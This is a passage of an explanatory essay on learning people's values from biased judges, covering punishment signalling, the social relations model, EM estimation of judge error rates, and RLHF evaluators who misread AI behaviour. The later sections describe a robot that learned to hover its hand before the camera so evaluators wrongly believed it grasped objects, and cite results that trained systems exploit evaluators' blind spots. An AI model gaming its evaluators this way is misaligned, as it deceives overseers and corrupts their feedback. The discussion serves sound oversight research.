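|---|---|---|
| One punishment | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Four punishments for the same act | 0.94 | 0.54 |
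| One punishment of the authority's friend | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| One punishment by an authority who has ignored three harmless acts | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The three harmless acts serve as a calibration sample because nobody disputes that they are harmless. A learner could test Alice in the same way by looking at what she recommends to friends who are known not to want a legal career.

Participants in Radkani and colleagues' experiments also learned more from verdicts that went against the authority's apparent interests. They changed their beliefs about an act more when an ally punished it or a competitor let it pass, though the evidence for this was weaker when they already knew the authority was just. They also judged the authority to be more just and less selfish when her choice harmed her own interests. That result depends on observers knowing how the choice affected her interests, and some participants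 did not accept what the scenario said about this.

When the facts are already known, a judge's verdicts can reveal her values. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* describes an experiment where participants saw unequal offers of money and learned how a "Teacher" responded to them. They became more likely to reject the kinds of unequal offer the Teacher disliked. The study's two explanations are that participants inferred the Teacher's general attitude to inequality from her feedback, or that they merely learned which response went with which offer.

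### Judges who perform for an audience

An authority who knows how observers reason can choose her verdicts to impress them. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, by Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), adds this motive to a model of punishment. The punisher considers both the direct consequences of each choice and how likely it is to give observers the impression she wants. If she wants to look unselfish, she may punish more readily when it costs her money and less readily when someone pays her to do it.

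The researchers compared this prediction with earlier experiments. In one, participants could spend up to 45 of their 50 cents to punish a stranger who had divided money unfairly. They were more likely to punish, and spent more on it, when a future partner in a game of trust was watching. In another, participants punished less in front of such a partner if they had first had a chance to help someone, perhaps because they had already been able to show generosity. In a third, a small payment for punishing made people less willing to do it, but a very large payment made them willing again.

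The audience and the payments changed people's verdicts without changing the offence, so an observer who judged wrongness by the severity of the punishment would have been misled. The model reproduces the pattern of results, but the researchers chose its settings to illustrate the idea rather than searching for the best fit. They also found no experiment that changed only the cost of punishing.

Impressing an audience is harder when its members disagree. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* simulates two kinds of authority facing a polarised public. One tries to change people's views about which acts are wrong, while the other tries to improve their opinion of her. Either could choose a harsh public punishment for reasons that have little to do with the offender.

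A learner can look for the effect of an audience by comparing what someone does in public and in private. Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Action understanding with presentational goals*, showed 100 Americans 16 stories about three characters. Red and Green first reveal whether they prefer apples or oranges. Red then chooses a fruit before Green does, once while the third character, Purple, is away and once while Purple is watching. Red's problem resembles that of a judge with an audience, although he isn't judging anyone. He has a personal goal (the fruit he likes), a social goal (helping or thwarting Green) and a presentational goal (what he wants Purple to think).

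In one story, Red and Green both prefer apples, and there is only one. Red takes it when Purple is away, but leaves it for Green when Purple is watching. Participants concluded that Red wanted Purple to think he liked Green, and were less sure whether he did. In another story, Red leaves the apple for Green in private and takes it in public. Participants inferred that Red liked Green but wanted to hide it.

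The researchers' model predicted participants' average answers well on whether Red liked Green (a correlation of 0.88) and what Red wanted Purple to think (0.96), but much less well on how much Red cared about Purple's opinion (0.52). The last correlation rose to 0.97 after the researchers made two changes they had not planned. They now assumed that participants took the question to mean how much Red wanted to seem friendly to Green, and that about a third simply checked whether his behaviour changed. A basic statistical model that used only the features of each story predicted the average answers about as well, but was worse at capturing how much participants disagreed.

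When someone's behaviour doesn't change, it is also hard in principle to infer how much he cares about an audience. If Red leaves the apple for Green in both scenes, he may not care what Purple thinks, or he may care a great deal and already be doing what he wants Purple to see. A learner would need a case in which being kind to Green and seeming kind to Purple required different choices.

The comparison also assumes that the private choice has no audience. Radkani and colleagues note that people seem to consider an audience even when experimenters describe their choices as anonymous. Suppose Alice rates a legal career 7 for Bea when Bea's mother is in the room, and 5 when Alice is alone with the learner. If nothing else has changed, the mother's presence added 2 points. But the learner is an audience too, and Alice may have given the 5 partly to impress him.

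## Groups in which several judges rate the same people

A learner who doubts Alice's account of Bea can ask Bea's other friends. If Carl and Dana also think a legal career would suit Bea, Alice's love of the law seems less likely to explain her answer. But the friends could agree because they all make the same mistake rather than because they all know Bea well.

### Separating the judge from the target

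The psychologists David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed a standard way to analyse such ratings in the late 1970s. In their social relations model, as Kenny (2021) summarises it, one person's rating of another has several components, which add up:

rating = group mean + judge effect + target effect + relationship effect + error

The judge effect is how much higher or lower a judge rates people than other judges do. The target effect is how much higher or lower judges rate one person, the target, than they rate other people. The relationship effect is specific to how that judge sees that target.

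To separate these effects, researchers need each judge to rate several targets and several judges to rate each target. *The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010) describes two designs that do this. In a round robin, everyone in a group rates everyone else. In a block design, researchers divide the group in two, and each person rates everyone in the other half. Suppose Alice, Carl and Dana rate how much a legal career would appeal to Bea and two other friends.

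| Judge | Bea | Finn | Gita | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Carl | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Dana | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Average received | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The ratings Alice gives average 2 points above the group mean of 5, so her judge effect is +2. The ratings Bea receives average 1 point below it, so her target effect is −1. From these effects, we would expect Alice to rate law 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 for Bea. She gave it 7, which leaves 1 point for the relationship effect and error. Back and Kenny point out that separating those two requires at least two observations of the same pair. If Alice's rating for Bea is again a point higher than expected next month, the extra point is probably a relationship effect.

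A learner with this table can remove Alice's general enthusiasm for law without knowing whether it comes from projection, paternalism or a habit of scoring high. The remaining differences between targets may still be too small, as with the annotators who judged two groups. The method also can't help with the Wisconsin couples, because each surrogate predicted only her spouse's wishes, and her general tendencies can't be separated from her view of her spouse.

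### How much depends on the judge

Most studies that use the model concern personality traits, and results for preferences could differ. For ratings of the Big Five, psychologists' five broad dimensions of personality, Kenny attributes about 25% of the variation to judge effects, so a judge's ratings of two people correlate at about 0.25. Target effects, which measure how much judges agree, account for about 20% among strangers and about 40% among people who have known the target for a long time. Relationship effects account for 42% of the variation in trait ratings, and 57% when people rate how much they like one another. These are separate averages, so they need not add up to 100%.

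Judge effects shrink as people get to know one another, from 32% of the variation in first impressions to 22% when the judge is very familiar with the target. Kenny considers this consistent with the view that a judge effect is partly a guess about what other people are like. It also fits the earlier suggestion that Alice's projection should fade as she sees more of Bea's choices. But judge effects have other sources too. Some people see others more favourably than other judges do, perhaps because they like this particular group or are in a good mood.

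The large share of relationship effects is a problem for a learner who averages the judges' ratings. Suppose Bea has told only Carl about her evenings at the piano, so he rates law lower for her than he otherwise would. His relationship effect reflects what he knows, but the learner dilutes it by averaging his rating with Alice's and Dana's.

Relationship effects can also reflect affection. Kenny reports a correlation of about 0.65 between relationship effects in liking and those in trait ratings. He adds that researchers don't know whether liking someone leads to thinking well of them or results from it. Relationship effects also don't always last. In one study of people who knew each other fairly well, they correlated at only 0.28 over nearly six months. A learner therefore can't assume that a judge with an unusual view of Bea has special knowledge of her.

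### What judges agree about

The social relations model identifies differences between judges, so it can't reveal a mistake they all share. If Alice, Carl and Dana all love the law and add 2 points to every rating, the group mean will rise by 2 and no judge effect will change. If all three assume that women want legal careers less than men do, Bea's target effect will fall, and a learner may mistake their assumption for information about Bea.

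Kenny's work on personality suggests that shared assumptions are common. In his PERSON model of why judges agree, judges who are strangers to a person agree only because they share stereotypes about appearance. As they see more of what the person does, stereotypes matter less and personality matters more, until personality accounts for all of the agreement. Kenny estimates that the shared stereotypes correlate with personality at 0.36, so strangers' agreement is partly accurate but would account for only about 13% of the real differences between people.

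Even the standard of truth in this model depends on judges. Kenny (2024), in *Glossary*, defines someone's personality as the average evaluation of all her possible acts by all possible judges, so those judges could not be wrong on average if they saw everything she could do. Armstrong similarly makes people's readings of one another part of the definition of their values. But if the standard is Bea's own answer about what she wants, every possible friend could be wrong even after watching everything she does.

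### Judges who see others as like themselves

A learner can check whether judges' own preferences explain their judge effects by asking the judges about themselves. Kenny measures assumed similarity by the correlation between how judges see themselves and how they see others in general. Suppose Alice, Carl and Dana rate a legal career 9, 6 and 3 for themselves, and their judge effects are +2, 0 and −2. The correlation is perfect, although three judges are far too few to estimate it reliably. In this example, a judge who rates law one point higher for themselves rates it two thirds of a point higher for others, on average.

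Psychologists have studied this tendency since at least 1931, when Daniel Katz and two colleagues reported that students who admitted cheating in exams believed cheating was far more widespread than other students did. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Tessa West and Kenny found that a person's rating of herself correlated at 0.25 with her rating of one other person, and that her ratings of two other people correlated with each other at 0.27. This suggests that people have a general picture of others that is more than a copy of themselves.

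How much similarity people assume depends on whom they are judging. Kenny reanalysed a study in which groups of smokers and nonsmokers discussed smoking. The assumed-similarity correlation was 0.77 when people judged members of their own group, but only 0.12 when they judged members of the other group. A learner who corrected all of a judge's ratings by the same amount could therefore correct too little when the judge rated people like herself and too much when she rated others.

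Judges' views of themselves can correlate with their views of others without projection. Kenny describes work by Hughes and colleagues that supports the idea that people bring out in others the behaviour they show themselves. If Alice talks about law at every dinner, her friends may show more interest in it around her than they do elsewhere. If she then rated them as interested in law, she would be accurately describing what she had seen, even if she had a poor idea of what they wanted.

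### The pull of the truth and the pull of the judge's own position

To find out whether assumed similarity misleads judges, a researcher also needs the targets' answers. West and Kenny's truth and bias model uses them to estimate how strongly judgments follow the truth and how strongly they follow something else, such as the judge's own position:

judgment − average truth = d + t · (truth − average truth) + b · (own position − average own position) + error

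The truth force, t, and the bias force, b, correspond to the two coefficients in the regression for surrogates. The constant d is the directional bias, or how much judges overestimate or underestimate on average. It has this meaning because the other quantities in the equation are measured from their averages.

Suppose many people rate a legal career for themselves and predict how a friend would rate it. The friends' own ratings average 5, and a researcher estimates that d is 1, t is 0.3 and b is 0.5. One judge rates law 2 points higher for herself than the average judge does, and her friend rates it 3. We would expect her to predict 5 + 1 + 0.3 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 = 6.4, which is 3.4 points too high. Directional bias explains 1 point of the error, and her unusual enthusiasm for law explains another. The other 1.4 points arise because her prediction doesn't fully reflect how much less her friend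 likes law than the average friend does.

If the researcher had used only the social relations model, the 1-point directional bias would have been part of the group mean. Nobody could have distinguished it from a real liking for law among the targets.

A judge who follows her own position may also follow the truth, and her position may even help her do so. If judges' and targets' own answers vary equally and correlate at ρ, judgments will rise on average by t + bρ for each extra point in the target's answer. With the same forces and a ρ of 0.4, the increase is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Two fifths of this apparent sensitivity to the target comes from judges projecting their own answers onto people who tend to resemble them. A learner using the same judges for people unlike them should not expect that part to remain.

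### Estimating errors without the right answers

Often the learner doesn't have the targets' answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each judge's error rates without those answers. They were interested in patient records, where observers may make mistakes and the true answer may never be available.

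Their method gives each judge a table of error rates, which contains the probability of each answer she could give for each possible truth. If the learner knew these tables, it could calculate the probable truth from the judges' answers. If it knew the truth, it could count the judges' errors. Since it knows neither, it starts with a guess, such as the majority answer to each question, and improves the guess by repeating two steps. The software documentation from Toloka, a data-labelling company, describes them:

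- Estimate the probability of each possible truth from the judges' answers and the current error rates.
- Estimate the error rates again from the judges' answers and those probabilities.

Dawid and Skene call this procedure, the EM algorithm, a slow but sure way to find their estimates. A majority vote goes wrong when most judges are novices who make the same mistake and the only expert disagrees. The EM algorithm can do better, but only if the learner can tell from the judges' other answers who the expert is.

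A case with three judges shows where the information comes from. Suppose Alice, Carl and Dana say whether Bea would want each of several thousand jobs. We code "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and assume that:

- Bea would want half of the jobs.
- Each judge is equally likely to be wrong about jobs Bea wants and jobs she doesn't.
- Once we know whether Bea wants a job, one judge's error tells us nothing about whether another judge is wrong.

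A judge's reliability is the average product of her answer and the truth. A judge who is right with probability q has a reliability of 2q − 1, so one who is always right has a reliability of 1 and one who guesses has a reliability of 0. The learner cannot calculate this directly, but it can multiply two judges' answers to the same question and average the results. Under the assumptions above, that average equals the product of the two judges' reliabilities.

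Suppose the averages are 0.48 for Alice and Carl, 0.40 for Alice and Dana, and 0.30 for Carl and Dana. Multiplying the two averages that involve Alice and dividing by the third removes Carl and Dana:

(0.48 × 0.40) / 0.30 = 0.64

This is the square of Alice's reliability, which must be 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, Carl's is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and Dana's is 0.40/0.8 = 0.5. In that case Alice is right 90% of the time, Carl 80% and Dana 75%, although the learner has seen no answers from Bea.

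If Alice's reliability is −0.8, the other two judges' reliabilities are −0.6 and −0.5, and the three are right only 10%, 20% and 25% of the time. The data fit both accounts equally well, so to choose between them the learner must assume that the judges do better than chance. This assumption is reasonable, but the answers can't confirm it, just as Alice's ratings couldn't rule out that she subtracts each score from 10.

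The estimates also show how to combine conflicting answers. If Alice says that Bea would want a job and the other two say she wouldn't, the odds that Alice is right are 9 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 0.75, or a probability of about 43%, so the majority is slightly more likely to be right.

Two judges would not have been enough, because an average product of 0.48 fits reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 as well as 0.96 and 0.5. With three, the learner can usually even drop the assumptions about how many jobs Bea wants and about equal errors. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, which provide seven independent numbers because their frequencies must add up to 1. The learner needs all seven to estimate the share of jobs Bea wants and two error rates for each judge, so none are left to test the assumption that the judges' errors are independent.

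### When the judges share a projection

Suppose that assumption is false. Alice, Carl and Dana all value prestige, and each assumes that Bea does too. Bea doesn't care about prestige and wants her evenings free for the piano. A job's prestige is unrelated to the hours it requires. The judges say "yes" to jobs they consider prestigious. Alice's answers match the jobs' true prestige 90% of the time, Carl's 80% and Dana's 75%, and their errors are independent.

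The average products will again be 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. The learner will again conclude that the judges are right about Bea 90%, 80% and 75% of the time, but they are right only half the time. The calculation has correctly recovered the common factor behind their answers, which is prestige, and the learner has mistaken it for Bea's preference. If prestige matched Bea's wishes 60% of the time, the judges' real accuracy would still be only 58%, 56% and 55%.

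More judges of the same kind would not help. With a fourth judge, the learner would have more independent numbers than unknowns and could test whether a single common factor explained all the answers, but the answers would pass this test if the fourth judge also valued prestige.

If only some judges share an error, the learner may blame the wrong judge. Suppose all three friends are right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, the average product would be 0.36 for every pair. But Alice and Carl share some misconceptions about Bea, which raise their average to 0.60. The calculation now gives an accuracy of 89% for each of them and 73% for Dana. Her estimated accuracy falls because she doesn't share their mistakes. If the learner removed the judge who agreed least with the others, it would remove Dana, the only one whose errors were independent.

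Real judges can also agree on wrong answers, as Republicans and Independents did about which comments on abortion would offend Democrats.

### Judges with different values

A learner can look for shared projection by choosing judges who want different things. Suppose it also gets answers from three musicians, who value free evenings and assume that Bea does too. The answers will agree within each group of friends, but the average product of answers from different groups will be close to zero, because prestige is unrelated to free evenings. No single common factor can explain this pattern, so at least one group must be following something other than Bea's wishes.

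The pattern doesn't show which group that is. The musicians are right here only because Bea shares their values, and they projected as much as the others did. If Bea cared mainly about helping people, both groups could be wrong.

The learner can discover more if the judges also have some knowledge of Bea. Suppose each judge rates the jobs on a scale adjusted to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, as do Bea's wishes and each group's values:

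rating = 0.5 · Bea's wish + 0.6 · the group's values + error

If Bea's wishes and the two groups' values are all unrelated, two judges from the same group will correlate at 0.5² + 0.6² = 0.61. Two judges from different groups will correlate at only 0.5² = 0.25, because Bea's wishes are all they have in common. A learner that assumes every judge gives Bea's wishes the same positive weight can recover that weight, 0.5, by taking the square root of 0.25. With three groups whose values are unrelated, the learner could choose one judge from each and use the earlier calculation for three judges, which doesn't require equal weights.

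This works only if the groups share nothing but information about Bea. If the two groups' values correlate at 0.5, ratings from different groups will correlate at 0.43, and the learner will overestimate the weight on Bea's wishes at 0.66. Lawyers and musicians may also disagree about prestige but hold the same stereotypes about women.

Some evidence suggests that people from different parts of someone's life see her similarly. Kenny cites a master's thesis by Alexis Geeza, who compared how roommates, friends, coworkers and family members see the same person's personality. Target effects correlated at 0.73 on average between pairs of these groups. This makes it less likely that the agreement within each group comes only from that group's own prejudices, though all the groups could still share a prejudice. The finding also may not apply to judgments of what someone wants, because people may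 show their personality more openly than their wishes.

### A few answers from the target

A more direct test is to ask Bea which of 20 randomly chosen jobs she would want. Alice should judge about 18 of them correctly if she is right 90% of the time, but only about 10 if she is following prestige. A judge with 90% accuracy would get 12 or fewer right less than one time in a thousand, so even this small calibration sample could expose the shared projection. It would also settle whether the judges do better or worse than chance, which the learner previously had to assume.

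If Bea answered questions only about prestigious jobs that left her evenings free and ordinary jobs with long hours, Alice's answers would match hers well, and the learner would wrongly trust Alice about other jobs. The learner can separate the two explanations only if Bea answers about prestigious jobs with long hours or ordinary jobs that leave her time for the piano.

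## Human evaluators who misread what an AI system did

Judges can also be wrong about what they are judging. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a training method in which people watch two short video clips of a system's behaviour and choose the one that comes closer to the goal. A program fits a reward function to their choices, and the system learns to maximise that reward. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. But a robot trained to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators mistook this for a grasp and rewarded it. Developers now use the method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

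In most of the earlier cases, the goal was to learn about the target, and the judge's own values made this harder. Here the goal is to learn the evaluator's values, so she is both the judge and the target, and the difficulty is her false belief about what the AI system did. The robot's evaluators sincerely approved of grasping, but a learner that attached their approval to the robot's real behaviour would infer that they liked a hand hovering in front of an object.

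OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the video to make depth easier to judge, but someone had to notice the mistake first. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to learn from evaluators who keep making mistakes. If the learner correctly models an evaluator as believing that the hand grasped a ball, it can attribute her approval to grasping.

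### Scoring what seems to have happened

Lang and Forré suppose that the evaluator cares about certain features of a system's behaviour, such as whether the hand is near the ball and whether it has grasped it. Each feature has a value to her, which may be negative. The real worth of the behaviour, by her own standards, is

worth = the sum, over all features, of (how far the feature is present) × (its value to her)

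She can't score the behaviour this way if she misreads it. Her score is instead

score = the sum, over all features, of (how far she believes the feature is present) × (its value to her)

The same values appear in both lines, so a learner that recovers them from her scores can calculate what the behaviour was really worth.

An evaluator's beliefs about what an AI system did may be wrong because she saw only part of it, or because she saw everything and did not understand it. For example, she could read every line of an attempted proof and still not know whether it is correct. She may also be unable to express her values as a number. Lang and Forré mostly assume that she can give a score, although an appendix covers choices between two clips.

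Suppose the evaluator watches the hand hover near the ball twice, once through a front camera and once through a side camera.

| Camera | What the hand did | What she believes it did | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | Near the ball, no grasp | Near the ball, grasped it | 5 |
| Side | Near the ball, no grasp | Near the ball, no grasp | 0 |

From the front, she always believes "near" and "grasped" together, so a score of 5 gives only the sum of their values. She may value being near at 0 and grasping at 5, or the reverse, or 2 and 3. More clips from the front would not rule out any of these possibilities. She believes the side view shows "near" alone, so her score for it shows that being near is worth 0 to her, and grasping is therefore worth 5.

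The learner can now work out that the behaviour in both clips was worth 0. It has also learned how much she values grasping, although the robot never grasped anything. A learner that ignored her beliefs would have ratings of 5 and 0 for the same behaviour, and might average them as if the difference were noise.

The calculation depends on knowing what she believed. She would give the same scores if she valued being near at 5, cared nothing about grasping, and thought the hand in the side view was nowhere near the ball. The scores can't rule this out, just as behaviour alone can't separate a person's planner from her rewards. Here, the learner could ask her what she saw. Small errors about her beliefs may also have only a limited effect on the estimates. If she suspected from the side that the hand might have a slight grip, and believed "grasped" to a degree of 0.2, she would score that clip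 1. A learner that assumed she saw no grasp at all would estimate that she valued being near at 1 and grasping at 4, instead of 0 and 5.

### When the scores are enough

Lang and Forré use the term ambiguity for what the scores leave open about the worth of behaviour. To find it, the learner takes every change in the evaluator's values that would leave all her scores the same, and calculates how each change would affect the worth of what the system can really do. In symbols,

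ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

Here E turns a set of values into scores, and ker(E) contains the changes in values that don't affect any score. V is the set of values that the learner considers possible, and Λ turns values into the real worth of each behaviour. With the front camera alone, the learner can add any amount to the value of "near" and subtract the same amount from the value of "grasped" without changing the scores, but the worth of hovering changes by that amount.

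Lang and Forré call the model of the evaluator's beliefs complete if the ambiguity is zero. They prove that it is complete whenever the features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted combination of the features she believed she saw. If we write "near" and "grasped" as a pair of numbers, hovering is (1, 0) and a real grasp is (1, 1). From the front, she always believes she saw (1, 1), and no multiple of that equals (1, 0). The side view adds (1, 0).

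This condition can hold even when she misreads every clip. Suppose the side camera is blurred, so she believes "grasped" to degree 0.5 and scores the clip 2.5. She has now misread both clips, but the learner can still calculate the worth of hovering. Twice her belief from the side minus her belief from the front is (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), so hovering is worth 2 × 2.5 − 5 = 0.

A learner can sometimes manage with less. The front view would be enough if the hand could never be near the ball without grasping it, because every behaviour would then involve both features or neither, and the learner would never need to separate the value of being near from the value of grasping. It would also be enough if the learner already knew that being near has no value in itself. That knowledge makes V smaller, but the learner could not use the front view to check whether it was correct.

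Lang and Forré also describe an evaluator who scores four pieces of computer code, one of which contains a security vulnerability that she does not notice. Since she doesn't believe that any of the four has a vulnerability, the learner can't tell from her scores how much she minds one, and might even conclude that she likes them. The problem is solved if she also scores a fifth piece with a vulnerability that she does notice. She still misreads the earlier piece, but the learner now knows enough about her values to lower its score on her behalf.

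The example also shows the limit of the method. If a system can produce a kind of flaw that she never recognises in anything, the learner cannot tell from her scores how much she minds it, unless it can infer this from something else it knows about her values. Lang and Forré developed the theory for systems more capable than their evaluators, where such flaws seem most likely.

### Models that are good enough

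A learner is unlikely to know every feature an evaluator cares about, let alone her beliefs about each one. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different model can replace the true one. They say a model covers the true model if, for any values the evaluator might have, it can reproduce both her scores and the real worth of every behaviour.

For example, a learner's model might distinguish between a hand to the left of the ball and a hand to the right, while the evaluator thinks of both only as "near". The learner's model covers the evaluator's because it can assign both positions the value she gives to "near". If she also considered whether the hand was grasping the ball, a learner's model with no feature for grasping could not cover hers.

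If a covering model is also complete, any values in it that fit the evaluator's scores will give the right worth for every behaviour, even if she has never thought in terms of those features. But a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the true one, and may be more so. If she has only seen the hand to the left of the ball, her scores don't determine how she values a hand to the right under the more detailed model. The learner can resolve this ambiguity by assuming that she values both positions equally.

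Lang and Forré work through a similar case on a grid of four squares. An evaluator watches a hand press a button, but she views the grid from below and cannot tell the upper squares from the lower ones. If the learner's model allows a scene and its upside-down version to have different values, the evaluator's scores are not enough to determine those values. The learner could add 1 to the value of pressing in one scene and subtract 1 in the other, and the scores would not change, because she considers the two equally likely. The ambiguity disappears if the learner assumes that she doesn't care which way up the scene is.

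Coverage can also be trivial. A model whose only feature is "goodness" fits any evaluator's judgments, but to specify it, the learner would already have to know how good each behaviour is by the evaluator's standards. The approach is useful only if the evaluator's beliefs are easier to model than her values.

### Using an AI system to model the evaluator

Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data. The procedure would have four steps:

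- Give a capable model the full record of what the system did, and treat the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, as the real features.
- Give an adapted version of the model what the evaluator saw, and treat its internal activity as the features she believed were present.
- Find the weights that best predict her scores from these believed features.
- Apply the same weights to the real features to calculate the worth of what the system did.

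The proposal relies on evidence that foundation models represent many human concepts in a simple, linear way. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to translate a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. If a translation of this kind could turn both sets of internal activity into the evaluator's own concepts and beliefs, the model would cover hers, even if nobody ever found the translation.

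The second step is the most speculative, because the adapted model must fail to notice whatever the evaluator fails to notice. If she only lacks information, for example because a camera was badly placed, it may be enough to show the same model only what she saw. If she also lacks expertise, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, training it further to do so, or using an earlier and less capable version of it.

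A model told to think like an evaluator may give the answers she would give without its internal activity matching her beliefs. Lang and Forré cite studies in which a model's internal activity indicated whether a statement was true even when the model's answer was false. An adapted model might therefore answer that a hand had grasped an object while its internal activity still indicated that the hand was empty. However, they also cite a model trained to predict human choices whose internal activity helped predict people's brain activity. An earlier version of a model has a different weakness, because its blind spots may be unlike a person's.

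Lang and Forré call these ideas preliminary and suggest trying them first on simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

An experiment on a related problem suggests that people's beliefs about AI systems may be hard to model. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) showed 300 people short sequences of moves on a grid and asked which of two goals each player was heading for. When the players made no effort to be understood, people were right only about 55% to 60% of the time. The researchers' model predicted people's guesses better than simpler models did, but the guesses were very noisy. A learner could therefore model the average evaluator well and still be wrong about what a particular one believed.

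Yu and colleagues had more success in changing what people saw. They trained players to move in ways that, according to the belief model, would reveal their goals, and people then identified the goals much more accurately. Like OpenAI's white lines, this makes people less likely to misread the behavior in the first place. However, the participants were not giving feedback for training, and a system trained on such feedback might gain from being misread.

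### Systems that profit from being misread

Training can make an evaluator's mistakes more common. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates an earlier result by Lang and colleagues that a worse behaviour can appear best only if the evaluator overrates it by enough to offset its lower real value. Suppose an evaluator correctly scores one way of grasping at 8, and another is worth only 5. The second will score higher only if she overrates it by more than 3. A system trained to maximise her scores will therefore tend to learn the behaviours she overrates most.

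*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches a stronger conclusion about systems that answer questions. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every system that meets the paper's definition of robust capability will simulate the evaluation instead of reporting the truth. In the robot example, such a system would learn to answer "grasped" whenever the hand appeared from the front to have grasped the ball.

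A belief model is meant to correct the scores before the system learns from them. But the theorem is not limited to human evaluations, so it would presumably also apply to scores that a belief model had corrected badly. If the belief model made learnable mistakes of its own, the system could learn those instead.

Lang and Forré's scores also have no term for reporting error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators' answers don't express a settled preference. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets reversed the majority's view on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Knowing what an annotator believed about an AI system's answer would not help a learner much if the annotator had no stable view of such answers.

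### Beliefs about what the system can do

Even an evaluator who sees exactly what a system did may judge it by what she expects it to do next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but an evaluator who thinks the car will make mistakes should prefer the long one, even if a clip shows it driving flawlessly beside the cliff.

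In a simpler version, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one leads to a second choice that earns either 10 or −10. If the evaluator believes that the system will make the right second choice with probability p, the risky action is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

She should prefer the risky action only if p is above 0.5. As in Tsakas's insurance example, different beliefs and values can lead to the same choice. She would value it at 2 if she thought p was 0.6, or if she thought p was 0.5 but counted a loss as −6 instead of −10.

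Researchers usually assume that evaluators judge the clip alone or imagine that the system acts perfectly after it ends. Dandekar and colleagues argue that evaluators should instead hold whatever beliefs would produce the best system after training. They prove that, under idealised conditions, an error of δ in an evaluator's estimate of an action's value lowers the trained system's expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9, an error of 2 can lower the expected return by up to 20.

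A simulation tested how much evaluators' wrong beliefs matter in practice. Simulated evaluators trained an agent to cross a grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent sometimes moved at random, and the evaluators overestimated or underestimated how often it did so. The table shows the agent's average return after training.

| Evaluators assume | No random moves | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
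|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random moves | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Evaluators' correct beliefs about the agent gave the best result in three of the four columns. When the agent was clumsy, evaluators who assumed it was perfect taught it to walk too close to the cliffs. But when the agent made 10% of its moves at random, the same assumption worked better than the correct one.

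Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs. They randomly assigned 259 participants to three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no introductory video. All the participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. Every clip showed legal driving, but in one clip of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for error.

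Participants who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we drew one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the participants who saw no introductory video.

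These results come from a heavily filtered sample. Only 146 participants passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of them to leave 46 in each group. They also counted only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. Nobody seems to have repeated the study.

The introductory video could work for a learner like the rainfall in Koopmans's example, by changing the evaluator's beliefs but not her values. Participants' written comments suggest it did change their beliefs, because those who had seen the crash described the car's abilities less favourably. But watching a crash might also make people care more about safety, and the study could not separate the two effects.

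Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about a system's known limitations, or showing them its latest behaviour at intervals during training. This may make their beliefs more accurate, though evaluators without technical knowledge may struggle to use the information.

### Two sets of values in one score

When an evaluator scores a system on someone else's behalf, her scores also mix two people's values. Suppose an engineer rates the robot hand for a customer. Her scores depend on what she believes the hand did, how much she thinks the customer values each feature, and how much she values it herself. The condition below for separating the two sets of values comes from applying Lang and Forré's kind of algebra to the weighted average in the model of Alice's ratings, and is not one of their results.

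Let m be the list of values that the engineer attributes to the customer, with one number for each feature, and let v be the list of her own values. Leaving out reporting error, her judgments r are

r = A·m + B·v

Each row of A and B corresponds to one item she judges. The numbers in the row are the weights she gives to each value when judging that item. Suppose the learner knows A and B.

The learner will confuse two explanations if they produce the same judgments. If the attributed values differ by d between the two explanations, and her own values differ by e, this happens when

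A·d + B·e = 0

The attributed values are identifiable exactly when this equation forces d to be zero, which requires two conditions:

- A loses no information, so any change in the attributed values changes A·m.
- No nonzero pattern of judgments can be produced by both parts. In other words, if A·d equals B times some list of values, both must be zero.

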